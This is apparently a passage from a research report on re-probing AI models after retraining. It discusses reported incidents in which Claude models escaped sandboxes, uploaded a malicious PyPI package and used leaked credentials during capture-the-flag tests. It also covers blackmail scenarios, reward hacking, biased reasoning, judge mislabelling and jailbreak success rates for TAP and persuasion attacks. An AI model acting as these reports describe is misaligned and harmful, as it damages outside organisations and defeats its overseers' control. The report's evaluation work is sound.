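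Comparing the rows is risky too. A result of 5 out of 20 runs is compatible with a true rate between about 11% and 47%. The researchers also shaped the scenarios around particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the experiment. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody searched for a version of the scenario that would make it fail.

Two of these failures are also hard to classify as the same fault as blackmail. A model that threatens to expose an affair is protecting itself or its goal by harming someone, whereas a model that openly puts an experiment on hold has overstepped its authority for a reason that many people would respect.

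The false labels matter more directly for re-probing, because developers use Claude models to judge other Claude models. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the stated consequence, so that "compliant" transcripts would be trained away, Opus 4.8's rate of false labels on the same transcripts fell from 74% to 3%. A stricter definition of compliance also lowered the rate, to between 7% and 23% for the other Claude judges that had mislabelled most often. A developer who tells a judge how its verdicts will be used may therefore change the rate of failures found, even if the tested model stays the same.

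### The incidents that audits had missed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines those incidents and, more briefly, a fourth that the company found later. Each began as a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

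In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that their surroundings were simulated, but it has since changed its view. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly wrote that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic also found recklessness,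 which it describes as a willingness to keep pursuing the task when that could cause harm.

#### Running the scenario on other models

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation and tested eight released models on them. One simulation used a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Another used ordinary coding and data tasks that a model couldn't finish without trying to get out of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in.

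| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Tried to get out of the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Whether successive models appear to improve depends on which model the comparison starts from. The rate of severely harmful actions fell by 60% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 it rose from 22% to 31%, although with 150 runs per model that difference could be chance. Mythos 5 had an unusually high rate, and both newer models are roughly level with the other earlier models.

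The sandbox results look more like a trend. Attempts to leave the sandbox were common in the 4.6 models and rare or absent in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. (Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6.) Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave but still took a severely harmful action in a third of the capture-the-flag runs, so a model can do well on one of these closely related concerns and badly on the other.

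In every run where a model did serious harm in the capture-the-flag scenario, it had first described its situation, correctly, as fake in some way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded this less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to act harmfully when they did conclude it. Suspecting a test seems to have raised the measured rate of harmful behavior in this scenario, whereas it lowered the rate in the blackmail scenario. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the rates mean for real systems.

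The company also replayed the original transcripts up to the moment before a harmful step and let other models take the next turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time it continued the Mythos 5 transcript, while Mythos 5 itself declined about 23% of the time. But Opus 5 almost never declined when it continued a transcript from an internal research model that had attacked unrelated companies. Mythos 5.1 declined in roughly 75% to 85% of replays, whichever transcript it continued. The test used few transcripts, and a developer who replayed only the first would have thought Opus 5 was completely fixed.

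#### A held-out test of biased reasoning

Retraining on these incidents did not cause the lower rate in either newer model. Until the investigation, Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely or measuring it across training runs. To find out how it had changed, the company wrote 12 scenarios that weren't part of training, ran each one five times on each model, and had a judge score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

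Most earlier models, going back to Claude 4, averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. But Anthropic picked scenarios in which Mythos 5 and other released models had shown biased reasoning, which favors any model that wasn't used to choose them. The comparison within a single model's training is more convincing. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning to 1.7 near the end.

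The scores don't explain the harmful actions very well. Opus 4.6 reasoned in a more biased way than Mythos 5 on this test but took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often. Mythos Preview, an even earlier model in the Mythos line, averaged 2.4, so the behaviour worsened before it improved.

Anthropic tentatively attributes the reduction in bias to newer training environments, both for reinforcement learning generally and for alignment. It found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning lowered scores on the held-out test, which supports this explanation. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes, usually where the task's rules weren't enforced, but they didn't become more common as training went on. Anthropic found no single root cause and doesn't fully understand why Mythos 5 was so much worse.

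For the sandbox attempts, it suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its training tasks. A third simulation, based on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, gives this some support. None of the eight released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

If the explanation is right, this is an encouraging example of carry-over, because behaviour improved on a concern that nobody was targeting. It would also mean that the improvement had little to do with finding failures and training on them.

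Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. It has now added such scenarios to its standard tests.

Almost all the evidence so far comes from the company that made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. METR gets at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers were getting employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems for safety reviews.

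### Better on one attack, worse on another

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) shows that a model's resistance to jailbreaks can change unevenly. Franco tested Claude models for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, without Anthropic's involvement. The first version of the paper compared Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1.

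The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacker was an open model with its refusals removed, and it used two methods on all three targets. One was TAP, the branching search that worked so well against Gemini. The other rewrote each request once with a persuasive framing, such as a claim of authority, without using the target's replies to improve it. An attack counted as a success if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful. The table shows success rates in percent.

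| Kind of request | TAP: Opus 4.8 | TAP: Fable 5 | TAP: Fable 5.1 | Persuasion: Opus 4.8 | Persuasion: Fable 5 | Persuasion: Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, insults and bias | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 11.3 |
| Privacy | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Physical safety | 6.7 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| Crime and fraud | 11.5 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 15.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
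| Disinformation and politics | 5.4 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 8.8 | 5.6 | 10.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Intellectual property | 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Harmful advice and manipulation | 5.0 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Child safety | 18.6 | 10.2 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| All requests | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

Across both methods, the attack success rate fell from 5.8% on Opus 4.8 to 2.7% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Most of the rise came from persuasion, the attack that needed the fewest resources in the study. Fable 5.1 kept most of the improvement on cybersecurity requests but was much less resistant than Fable 5 to requests about crime and fraud.

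In the child safety row, TAP's success rate almost halved between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which Franco takes as evidence that targeted repair works. But persuasion went from almost never working to working 4.6% of the time, and the combined rate fell only from 5.2% to 5.0%. An evaluator who had re-tested child safety with TAP alone would have reported a clear success. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic tried to repair the child safety weakness.

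Some of the difference between the Fable models may come from the attacker, because Franco used one attacker model against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and a newer one against Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised every rate, so it couldn't explain why TAP did worse on child safety. That is reasonable, but the newer attacker might be better at persuasive writing in particular. Franco defends only the direction of the change, not its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle whether the attacker made a difference, but he hasn't done that yet.

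The models also differed in how often they replied. Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the attack prompts, Fable 5.1 to 76%, and Fable 5 to 56%. Among prompts that got a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and somewhat more often against Fable 5.1 (12.1%). Fable 5's resistance to TAP therefore came largely from not replying. Persuasion success rates still differed sharply, at 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% in the same order. These figures have the same weakness as comparisons of only finished tasks, because the models replied to different sets of prompts. Anthropic also runs separate cyber classifiers with the Fable models, so a tester who sees an empty reply can't always tell whether the model or a filter stopped the request.

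The ranking also depends partly on the judges. In the study's first version, which used a simple majority of three judges, TAP's success rate against Opus 4.8 was 11.5%. With the stricter panel, it was 8.5% against the same model. If two harmful verdicts out of five were enough to count an attack as successful, Opus 4.8 would do slightly worse than Fable 5.1 overall. Fable 5 does best under every rule.

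Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it into pieces, succeeded in less than 0.2% of almost 47,000 attempts against each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. These tricks seem to have stopped working because they have been publicized for years, but attackers who reword the request still get through.

### How far each comparison reaches

The four cases cover different parts of the ladder of re-tests from the first section.

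| Case | Replay set | Fresh probes | Nearby concerns | Distant concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak times | No result for the public attack on the later model | Experts' attacks on biological misuse | Other harmful requests, on one model only | Not tested |
| Blackmail | The published office scenario | Not reported | New workplace scenarios, on later models only | Fraud records, on later models only |
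| Cyber incidents | Original transcripts, with another model taking over | Simulated capture-the-flag task | Sandbox attempts and biased reasoning | Not tested |
| Fable and Opus | Fixed disguises are the closest equivalent, but not on Fable 5.1 | New attacks on the same requests | Comparisons across the ten categories | Not tested |

Blackmail has the most dramatic before-and-after result but the weakest evidence of carry-over, because that result comes from one scenario and there are no earlier results for the new scenarios. The simulated incidents and Franco's study provide better evidence about carry-over because both compare older and newer models on the same tests. In both, related concerns changed by very different amounts or in opposite directions.

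However, the columns rest on a guess, because "nearby" means near to what the developer trained on, and outsiders mostly don't know what that was for these models. For instance, cybersecurity requests may look like a nearby concern in Franco's study. But if Anthropic trained Fable 5 heavily on refusing them, they belong with the probed cases, and the low rates there are little evidence of how far any fix spread.

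## How should evaluators avoid rewarding only the cases already patched?

Unlike most outside evaluators, a developer can tell old cases from new ones, but it loses that advantage if it combines the results of all probes into a single score.

Suppose a test suite contains 900 old cases, which the developer collected over several rounds of probing and retraining, and 100 new probes of the same concerns.

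| | Old version passes | New version passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cases (900) | 630 (70%) | 891 (99%) | +29 points |
| Fresh probes (100) | 58 (58%) | 60 (60%) | +2 points |
| Pooled score (1,000) | 688 (68.8%) | 951 (95.1%) | +26.3 points |

The old cases account for 26.1 points of the 26.3-point drop. On the fresh probes, the finding rate fell only from 42% to 40%, a relative reduction of about 5%, compared with 97% on the old cases. Even that 2-point drop is uncertain, because with 100 fresh probes per version, the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

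The pooled score can also rise without the model improving. Suppose every version passes 99% of the archived cases and 60% of fresh cases. With 100 archived cases and 100 fresh cases, the pooled score is 79.5%. With 900 archived cases and the same number of fresh cases, it is 95.1%, and with 1,900 it is about 97%. A company that adds its patched findings to the suite after each round would see its score rise only because the archive grew.

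Evaluators can avoid this by planning the re-test before the developer retrains the model:

1. Divide the concerns, and not only the probes, into those to train on and those to hold out.
2. Seal the held-out probes as a reserve.
3. Match the trained and held-out probes for difficulty.
4. Fix the search effort and the judge.
5. Run the old and new versions side by side.
6. Let probers adapt to each version.
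7. Report each level of re-test separately.
8. Move used probes to the regression suite and write replacements.

### Splitting, sealing and matching the probes

Suppose evaluators have caught the coding assistant hiding its mistakes in five kinds of work: coding, invoices, scheduling, customer email and data analysis. They can hold out all the email and data analysis probes, plus a fifth of the probes from the other three kinds of work, and retrain on the rest. The email and data analysis probes then test whether the fix extends to kinds of work that the training left out, while the other held-out probes test whether it extends to new cases in the kinds that the training included. Holding out a random fifth of all the probes would test only the second, because every kind of work would also appear in the training.

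In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) split their data in a similar way. Their model had to keep a password secret, and they divided the data by password instead of by prompt, so every test used a password the model had never trained on. This split could show whether training carried over to new passwords, but the same kinds of attack appeared in both the training and test data. A developer worried about new kinds of attack would have to hold out some kinds of attack instead.

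A split fails if the held-out concern is too similar to the trained ones, or so different that its failures have another cause. It also fails if another team's training data already cover the held-out concern, so someone needs to search those data. A single split may also give an unusual result. Luz de Araujo and Roth withheld each class of test cases in turn, and a developer with enough computing power can do the same by training several copies of the model, each without a different concern.

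Sealing the reserve means the people who choose the training data and method can't see the probes or the transcripts. Probes can leak when outside evaluators test a model through the developer's servers, because those servers receive every probe and the developer may later train on the logs. An agreement to delete the logs helps, and so does running the model on machines the evaluators control.

To match difficulty, evaluators can run the old version on every probe several times and sort the probes into bands by how often it fails. A single run would put many probes in the wrong band by chance. Evaluators then randomly assign some probes from each band to training and some to the reserve. For held-out concerns, they can't swap probes between the two sides, but they can choose probes so that both sides have similar numbers in each band.

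Random draws can also miss rare types of failure. If only three probes use a particular trick and a fifth of all probes go to the reserve, there is about a 51% chance that the reserve gets none of the three. Evaluators can prevent this by sorting probes by type as well as by difficulty. Some developers make the reserve harder on purpose, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's more successful attacks. This makes the carry-over ratio harder to interpret, because the two reductions then come from probes of different difficulty.

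### Testing the two versions

Before they see any results, evaluators should write down how much effort probers will spend searching and what will count as a finding. If probers can break the old version in almost every scenario, a modest improvement won't show, so it helps to pick a search budget at which the old version fails perhaps half the time. Search effort that is equal in attempts can also be unequal in turns or hours. For example, 20 attempts may take an hour against the old version but only a few minutes against a retrained model that refuses early.

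Using the same judge for the re-test doesn't work if the developer also used that judge to reward the model in training, because the model may have learned what the judge misses. Using a different judge reduces this risk. The judge's instructions shouldn't mention what will happen to the transcripts, because such a statement substantially changed Opus 4.8's labels.

Running both versions side by side requires the developer to keep the old weights and product settings. The comparison is still unfair if evaluators chose the probes because the old version failed on them. Searching each version adaptively for failures helps. Evaluators give the probers the same budget for each version, collect the attacks that work on each, and then run both collections on both versions in new conversations. The table gives two invented outcomes.

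| Where probers found the attacks | Success on the old version | Success on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A: old version | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome A: new version | 55% | 58% |
| Outcome B: old version | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome B: new version | 5% | 58% |

In both outcomes, the attacks that probers found on the old version have mostly stopped working, and new ones work about as well as the old ones used to. In outcome A, the new attacks also work on the old version, so the developer fixed some weaknesses and left others in place. In outcome B, the new attacks hardly work on the old version, which suggests that the retraining introduced a new weakness. A developer who only replayed the old attacks would see the same 8% in both outcomes.

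Human probers learn as they go, so a team that tests the old version first will be better prepared for the new one. Evaluators can have half the probers start with each version, without telling them which is which. They should also give the probers enough time to learn how the new version behaves, because in an adaptive search that ends after an hour, probers may do little more than repeat techniques they already know.

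### Reporting and replacing

For the suite of 1,000, a fair report would give 99% on old cases and 60% on fresh probes, with the number of probes, the margin of error and the search effort for each. It would also state that nobody tested nearby concerns, because omitting this would make the report look more complete than it is.

Reporting results separately for too many concerns can mislead. If evaluators divide 400 probes among 20 concerns, each concern gets 20 probes, and a few will show large changes by chance. A developer could then publicise the most favourable results. Evaluators can prevent this by naming the main comparison in advance.

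Once developers have read a reserve probe's transcript or trained on it, the probe belongs in the regression suite, and the reserve needs a replacement. Replacement probes are rarely exactly as hard as the ones they replace, so evaluators should run both sets once on the old and new versions of the model. Suppose the new version fails 20% of the retired probes and 30% of the replacements. If the old version shows a similar gap, the replacements are probably harder. If the old version fails both sets equally often, the new version has probably overfitted to the retired probes.

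### How a reserve wears out

A reserve can lose its value even if nobody trains on it or reads it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *The reusable holdout*. They created 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and one of two labels, chosen at random with equal probability. The attributes could not predict the labels, so no method could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases.

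An imaginary analyst then followed a common procedure. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training set, kept those that also seemed to predict it in the holdout set, and combined 500 of them into one classifier. The classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time when tested on the same holdout set. Although the analyst had used the holdout set only to check results, they had chosen which attributes to keep based on those checks.

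Developers do something similar when they try a dozen training methods, check each on the reserve, and keep the best. Hardt (2015), in a post also called *The reusable holdout*, gives the example of a company that tests improvements on an internal benchmark before deploying them. If staff keep adjusting the system in response to the scores, the benchmark may eventually become unreliable.

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question, it compares the average result on the training set with the average on the holdout set:

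- If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the holdout set.
- If they differ by more than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the holdout result with some random noise added.

The threshold also varies randomly. Together these measures limit how much any single holdout case can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. The answers then mostly reflect the wider population and reveal little about the particular cases in the set. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout stopped the classifier from appearing better than it was. When a few attributes did predict the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

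Repeated use still makes the holdout set less reliable, but much more slowly. According to Hardt, the number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of cases in the set. Uses count toward this limit mainly when the two sets give different results. Every test of a shallow fix would count, because the model would do well on the open probes and badly on the sealed ones, so a developer who tests many shallow fixes would reach the limit quickly.

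The method also needs far more cases than most reserves hold. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives a bound on how much the answers can depend on any one case:

leakage bound = 2B / (σn)

Here B is the number of disagreements the algorithm may report before it stops answering, σ is the amount of noise, and n is the number of holdout cases. With 10,000 cases, ten disagreements and noise of 0.01 (1 percentage point), the bound is 0.2. With 200 cases, the same bound would require noise of 0.5 (50 percentage points), which would make the answers useless. The bound is a worst case, so a real reserve may last longer than it implies, but the algorithm can't be relied on to keep a reserve of a few hundred probes usable.

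A simpler option is to tell the developer less. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a system that answers only yes or no. An evaluator could say whether the finding rate on the reserve is below 5% without giving the rate. Ten such answers have at most 1,024 possible combinations, so they give the developer far less to adapt to than ten exact scores would. For a small reserve, it is probably best to use each part for one release decision and then retire it.

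### Failures that no reserve contains

Sealing a reserve can't help with a kind of failure that isn't in it. Schwarzer and Niekum studied this problem for the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which uses the worst results in a small test to predict the worst result in a much larger deployment. They found that the forecasts usually predict a worse failure than actually occurs. But if the test misses a rare and severe kind of failure, the forecast can be far too optimistic.

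In one experiment, about 1.5 in 1,000 layouts of a simple grid game were full of traps. A test of 100 layouts would contain no trap-filled layout about 86% of the time, while a deployment of 2,000 layouts would contain at least one about 95% of the time. In one example from the password experiment, the forecast implied that the most dangerous prompt would have about a 35% chance of making the model reveal its password. The actual chance was about 93%, because the highest-risk prompts in the small sample included none of the rare computer-optimised attacks.

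Schwarzer and Niekum then trained models so that their failures would be easier to forecast. In the simplest version, the models often became predictable by getting worse. In the illustration, the forecast for the most dangerous prompt became accurate because training made the model almost certain to fail on it. The forecast and the actual chance of failure were both about 98%.

The researchers fixed this by blocking any training update that would raise a prompt's risk. The leak probability on the worst prompt then fell about as much as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but the squared forecast error fell about 60-fold, compared with less than 20-fold for fine-tuning. However, the main model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the training data included the rare type of attack. The method can therefore make a known rare failure easier to forecast, but the experiments don't show that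 it would help with one nobody has thought of.

The best protection against such gaps is to draw probes from different sources, including people who don't know what the developer trained on and users who report failures. Splitting the same pool into new training and test sets won't add a type of failure that the pool lacks.

### Finding many faults or preventing many failures

Finding many faults doesn't necessarily make a product much safer. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) analysed this problem for ordinary software in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, comparing debug testing with operational testing. In debug testing, testers look where they expect to find faults. In operational testing, they draw test cases at random from the situations users are expected to meet.

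Frankl and colleagues judged each approach by how often the software would still fail in use after programmers had repaired every fault that the tests revealed. If users trigger fault i with probability qᵢ, and one test reveals it with probability dᵢ, then after T tests:

expected failure rate in use = sum over all faults of qᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)^T

In operational testing, dᵢ equals qᵢ, so testers tend to find the most common failures first. In debug testing, dᵢ depends on the testers' skill and where they look. They can do much better than random sampling if they look in the right places, but they can also find fault after fault that users would almost never meet, which the researchers call the "debugger's nightmare".

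In one example, a program has a large fault that affects 1% of uses and five small faults that affect 0.1% each. The goal is to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1% or less with six tests.

| Testing approach | Chance of finding any fault | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, certain to find all five small faults | 100% | 100% |
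| Debug testing, 50% chance of finding each small fault | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Debug testing, certain to find four small faults but likely to miss the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

In the last two rows, the debug testers almost always find something to repair, yet they reach the goal less often than the operational testers. But they leave a slightly lower failure rate on average, about 1.2% and 1.1% compared with 1.4%, so the better approach depends on what the developer wants. Frankl and colleagues describe the example as somewhat contrived, and it uses only six tests.

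The model also assumes that each repair removes the whole fault. Frankl and colleagues note that a programmer may repair only the part that the test exposed, and that how the tester found the failure can encourage this. The assumption is much weaker for language models, because retraining often produces shallow fixes. If a fault affects 1% of uses and retraining fixes only a tenth of those cases, the fault will still affect 0.9% of uses.

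Re-probing needs both red teaming and random sampling. Red teams search for serious failures that random sampling would rarely reach, and this may be the only practical way to find extremely rare ones, but their searches can't prove that a failure is rare. A random sample of realistic tasks shows how often users will meet the failures that remain.

### What to pay probers for

A company that pays for each finding gives probers a reason to submit easy variations of the same fault. Suppose a prober can spend a week on any one of four tasks. The figures in the table are invented. Expected harm is the number of failures per month multiplied by the cost of each failure.

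| What the prober submits | Findings | New faults | Cost per failure | Failures in use per month | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rewordings of a fault already reported | 50 | 0 | $20 | No additional ones | No addition |
| A strange prompt that makes the assistant hide an error | 1 | 1 | $20 | 1 | $20 |
| A rare case in which it conceals a leaked password | 1 | 1 | $50,000 | 0.01 | $500 |
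| A common case in which it reports skipped tests as passed | 1 | 1 | $20 | 1,000 | $20,000 |

Paying for failures by count is cheap to administer but favours rewordings of known cases. These rewordings have some use as training data, but they mostly enlarge the replay set.

Paying for novelty would reward the other three submissions equally, so a sensible prober would choose whichever is easiest to find. Someone would also have to decide what counts as new. The automated attackers that He and colleagues studied could satisfy measures of variety with superficial changes, and people paid for novelty could do the same. A rewording deserves payment if it still works after the developer claims to have fixed the fault, because it shows that the fix was shallow.

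If the company pays by severity, the leaked password earns the most. This draws attention to failures that would do serious damage, but it also encourages elaborate scenarios that are unlikely to happen.

Expected harm in use favours the skipped tests, which cause by far the most total damage. It is also the closest to the measure that Frankl and colleagues used. They counted how often a fault causes failures but not the consequences, though they suggest that testers could apply the analysis separately to each level of severity. The weakness of this scheme is that it relies on estimates of frequency, which can easily be wrong by a factor of 100 for a rare disaster. For deliberate attacks, the frequency also changes once an attacker publishes a working method.

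A workable compromise is to pay probers for their time and add bonuses for new faults based on their estimated harm, with a separate bonus for severe failures whose frequency nobody can estimate well. Probers then earn something even when a thorough search finds nothing, so they have less reason to stretch the definition of a finding or avoid models that have improved.

If bonuses or release dates depend on a known set of tests, a developer's staff will train the model towards those tests, perhaps without meaning to. The people who write the reserved tests and pay the probers should therefore not report to the team whose retraining they are checking.

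### Should developers withhold known failures from training?

Holding out a concern means leaving a known failure untreated, at least temporarily. If that failure could hurt users, it is hard to defend keeping it out of training just to get a better measurement. The objection is strongest when evaluators hold out a whole concern, because retraining on coding mistakes, for example, may not fix the held-out errors in customer email.

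Training on the failures that were found may achieve less than it seems to, as honeypot training did for Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues prefer training data that differ from the tests, because improvement on the tests then gives more reason to expect improvement in situations nobody has tested. But withholding a fix gains little when the fault is narrow, such as one specific jailbreak that a developer knows about and can block.

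Developers can often train on every known finding and still measure the change, as long as they keep the old version. Evaluators can write new probes after the retraining and run them on both versions. The people writing the probes should not know which examples the developer used, or they may produce near-copies of them.

To test a whole concern, the developer can train the released model on everything and an experimental copy on everything except that concern. The copy's results on the omitted concern show how far the training method carries over. This takes more computing power, and the results describe the method and the copy, not strictly the released model.

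A less demanding version is to hold the concern out of training while choosing a training method and add it just before release. The final model then differs from the one evaluators tested, so it needs another round of tests with new probes.

If a developer withholds a known failure from a released model's retraining data, filters or human review might limit the harm in the meantime. Evaluators would need to switch off these safeguards during the re-test, or they would measure the safeguards instead of the retraining. For severe failures with known victims, it seems better to train on every example and create new probes.

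### What the EU code of practice asks for

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories accept that evaluation is part of a model's whole life cycle and recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safety measures work.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the code requires a full risk assessment around major decisions, such as releasing a model or significantly updating one. If a developer finds an unacceptable risk, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin adds that developers must run lighter evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life, and another full assessment before they update the Model Report, the document that sets out the model's risks and safeguards.

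According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the developer has already shown the model to be comparably safe or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access would help them separate the effect of retraining from that of filters.

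A developer might use the exception for comparably safe models to argue that a lightly retrained model is at least as safe as its predecessor and doesn't need new outside tests. If the evidence comes mainly from old cases, the developer would be relying on the same pooled score that rose from 68.8% to 95.1%.

Repeating an assessment until the model passes also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a model isn't safe enough but has a 10% chance of passing any one round by luck. If the developer's changes have no effect and each round uses new probes, the model has about a 41% chance of passing at least once in five rounds. Evaluators can offset this by requiring stronger evidence at each retest.
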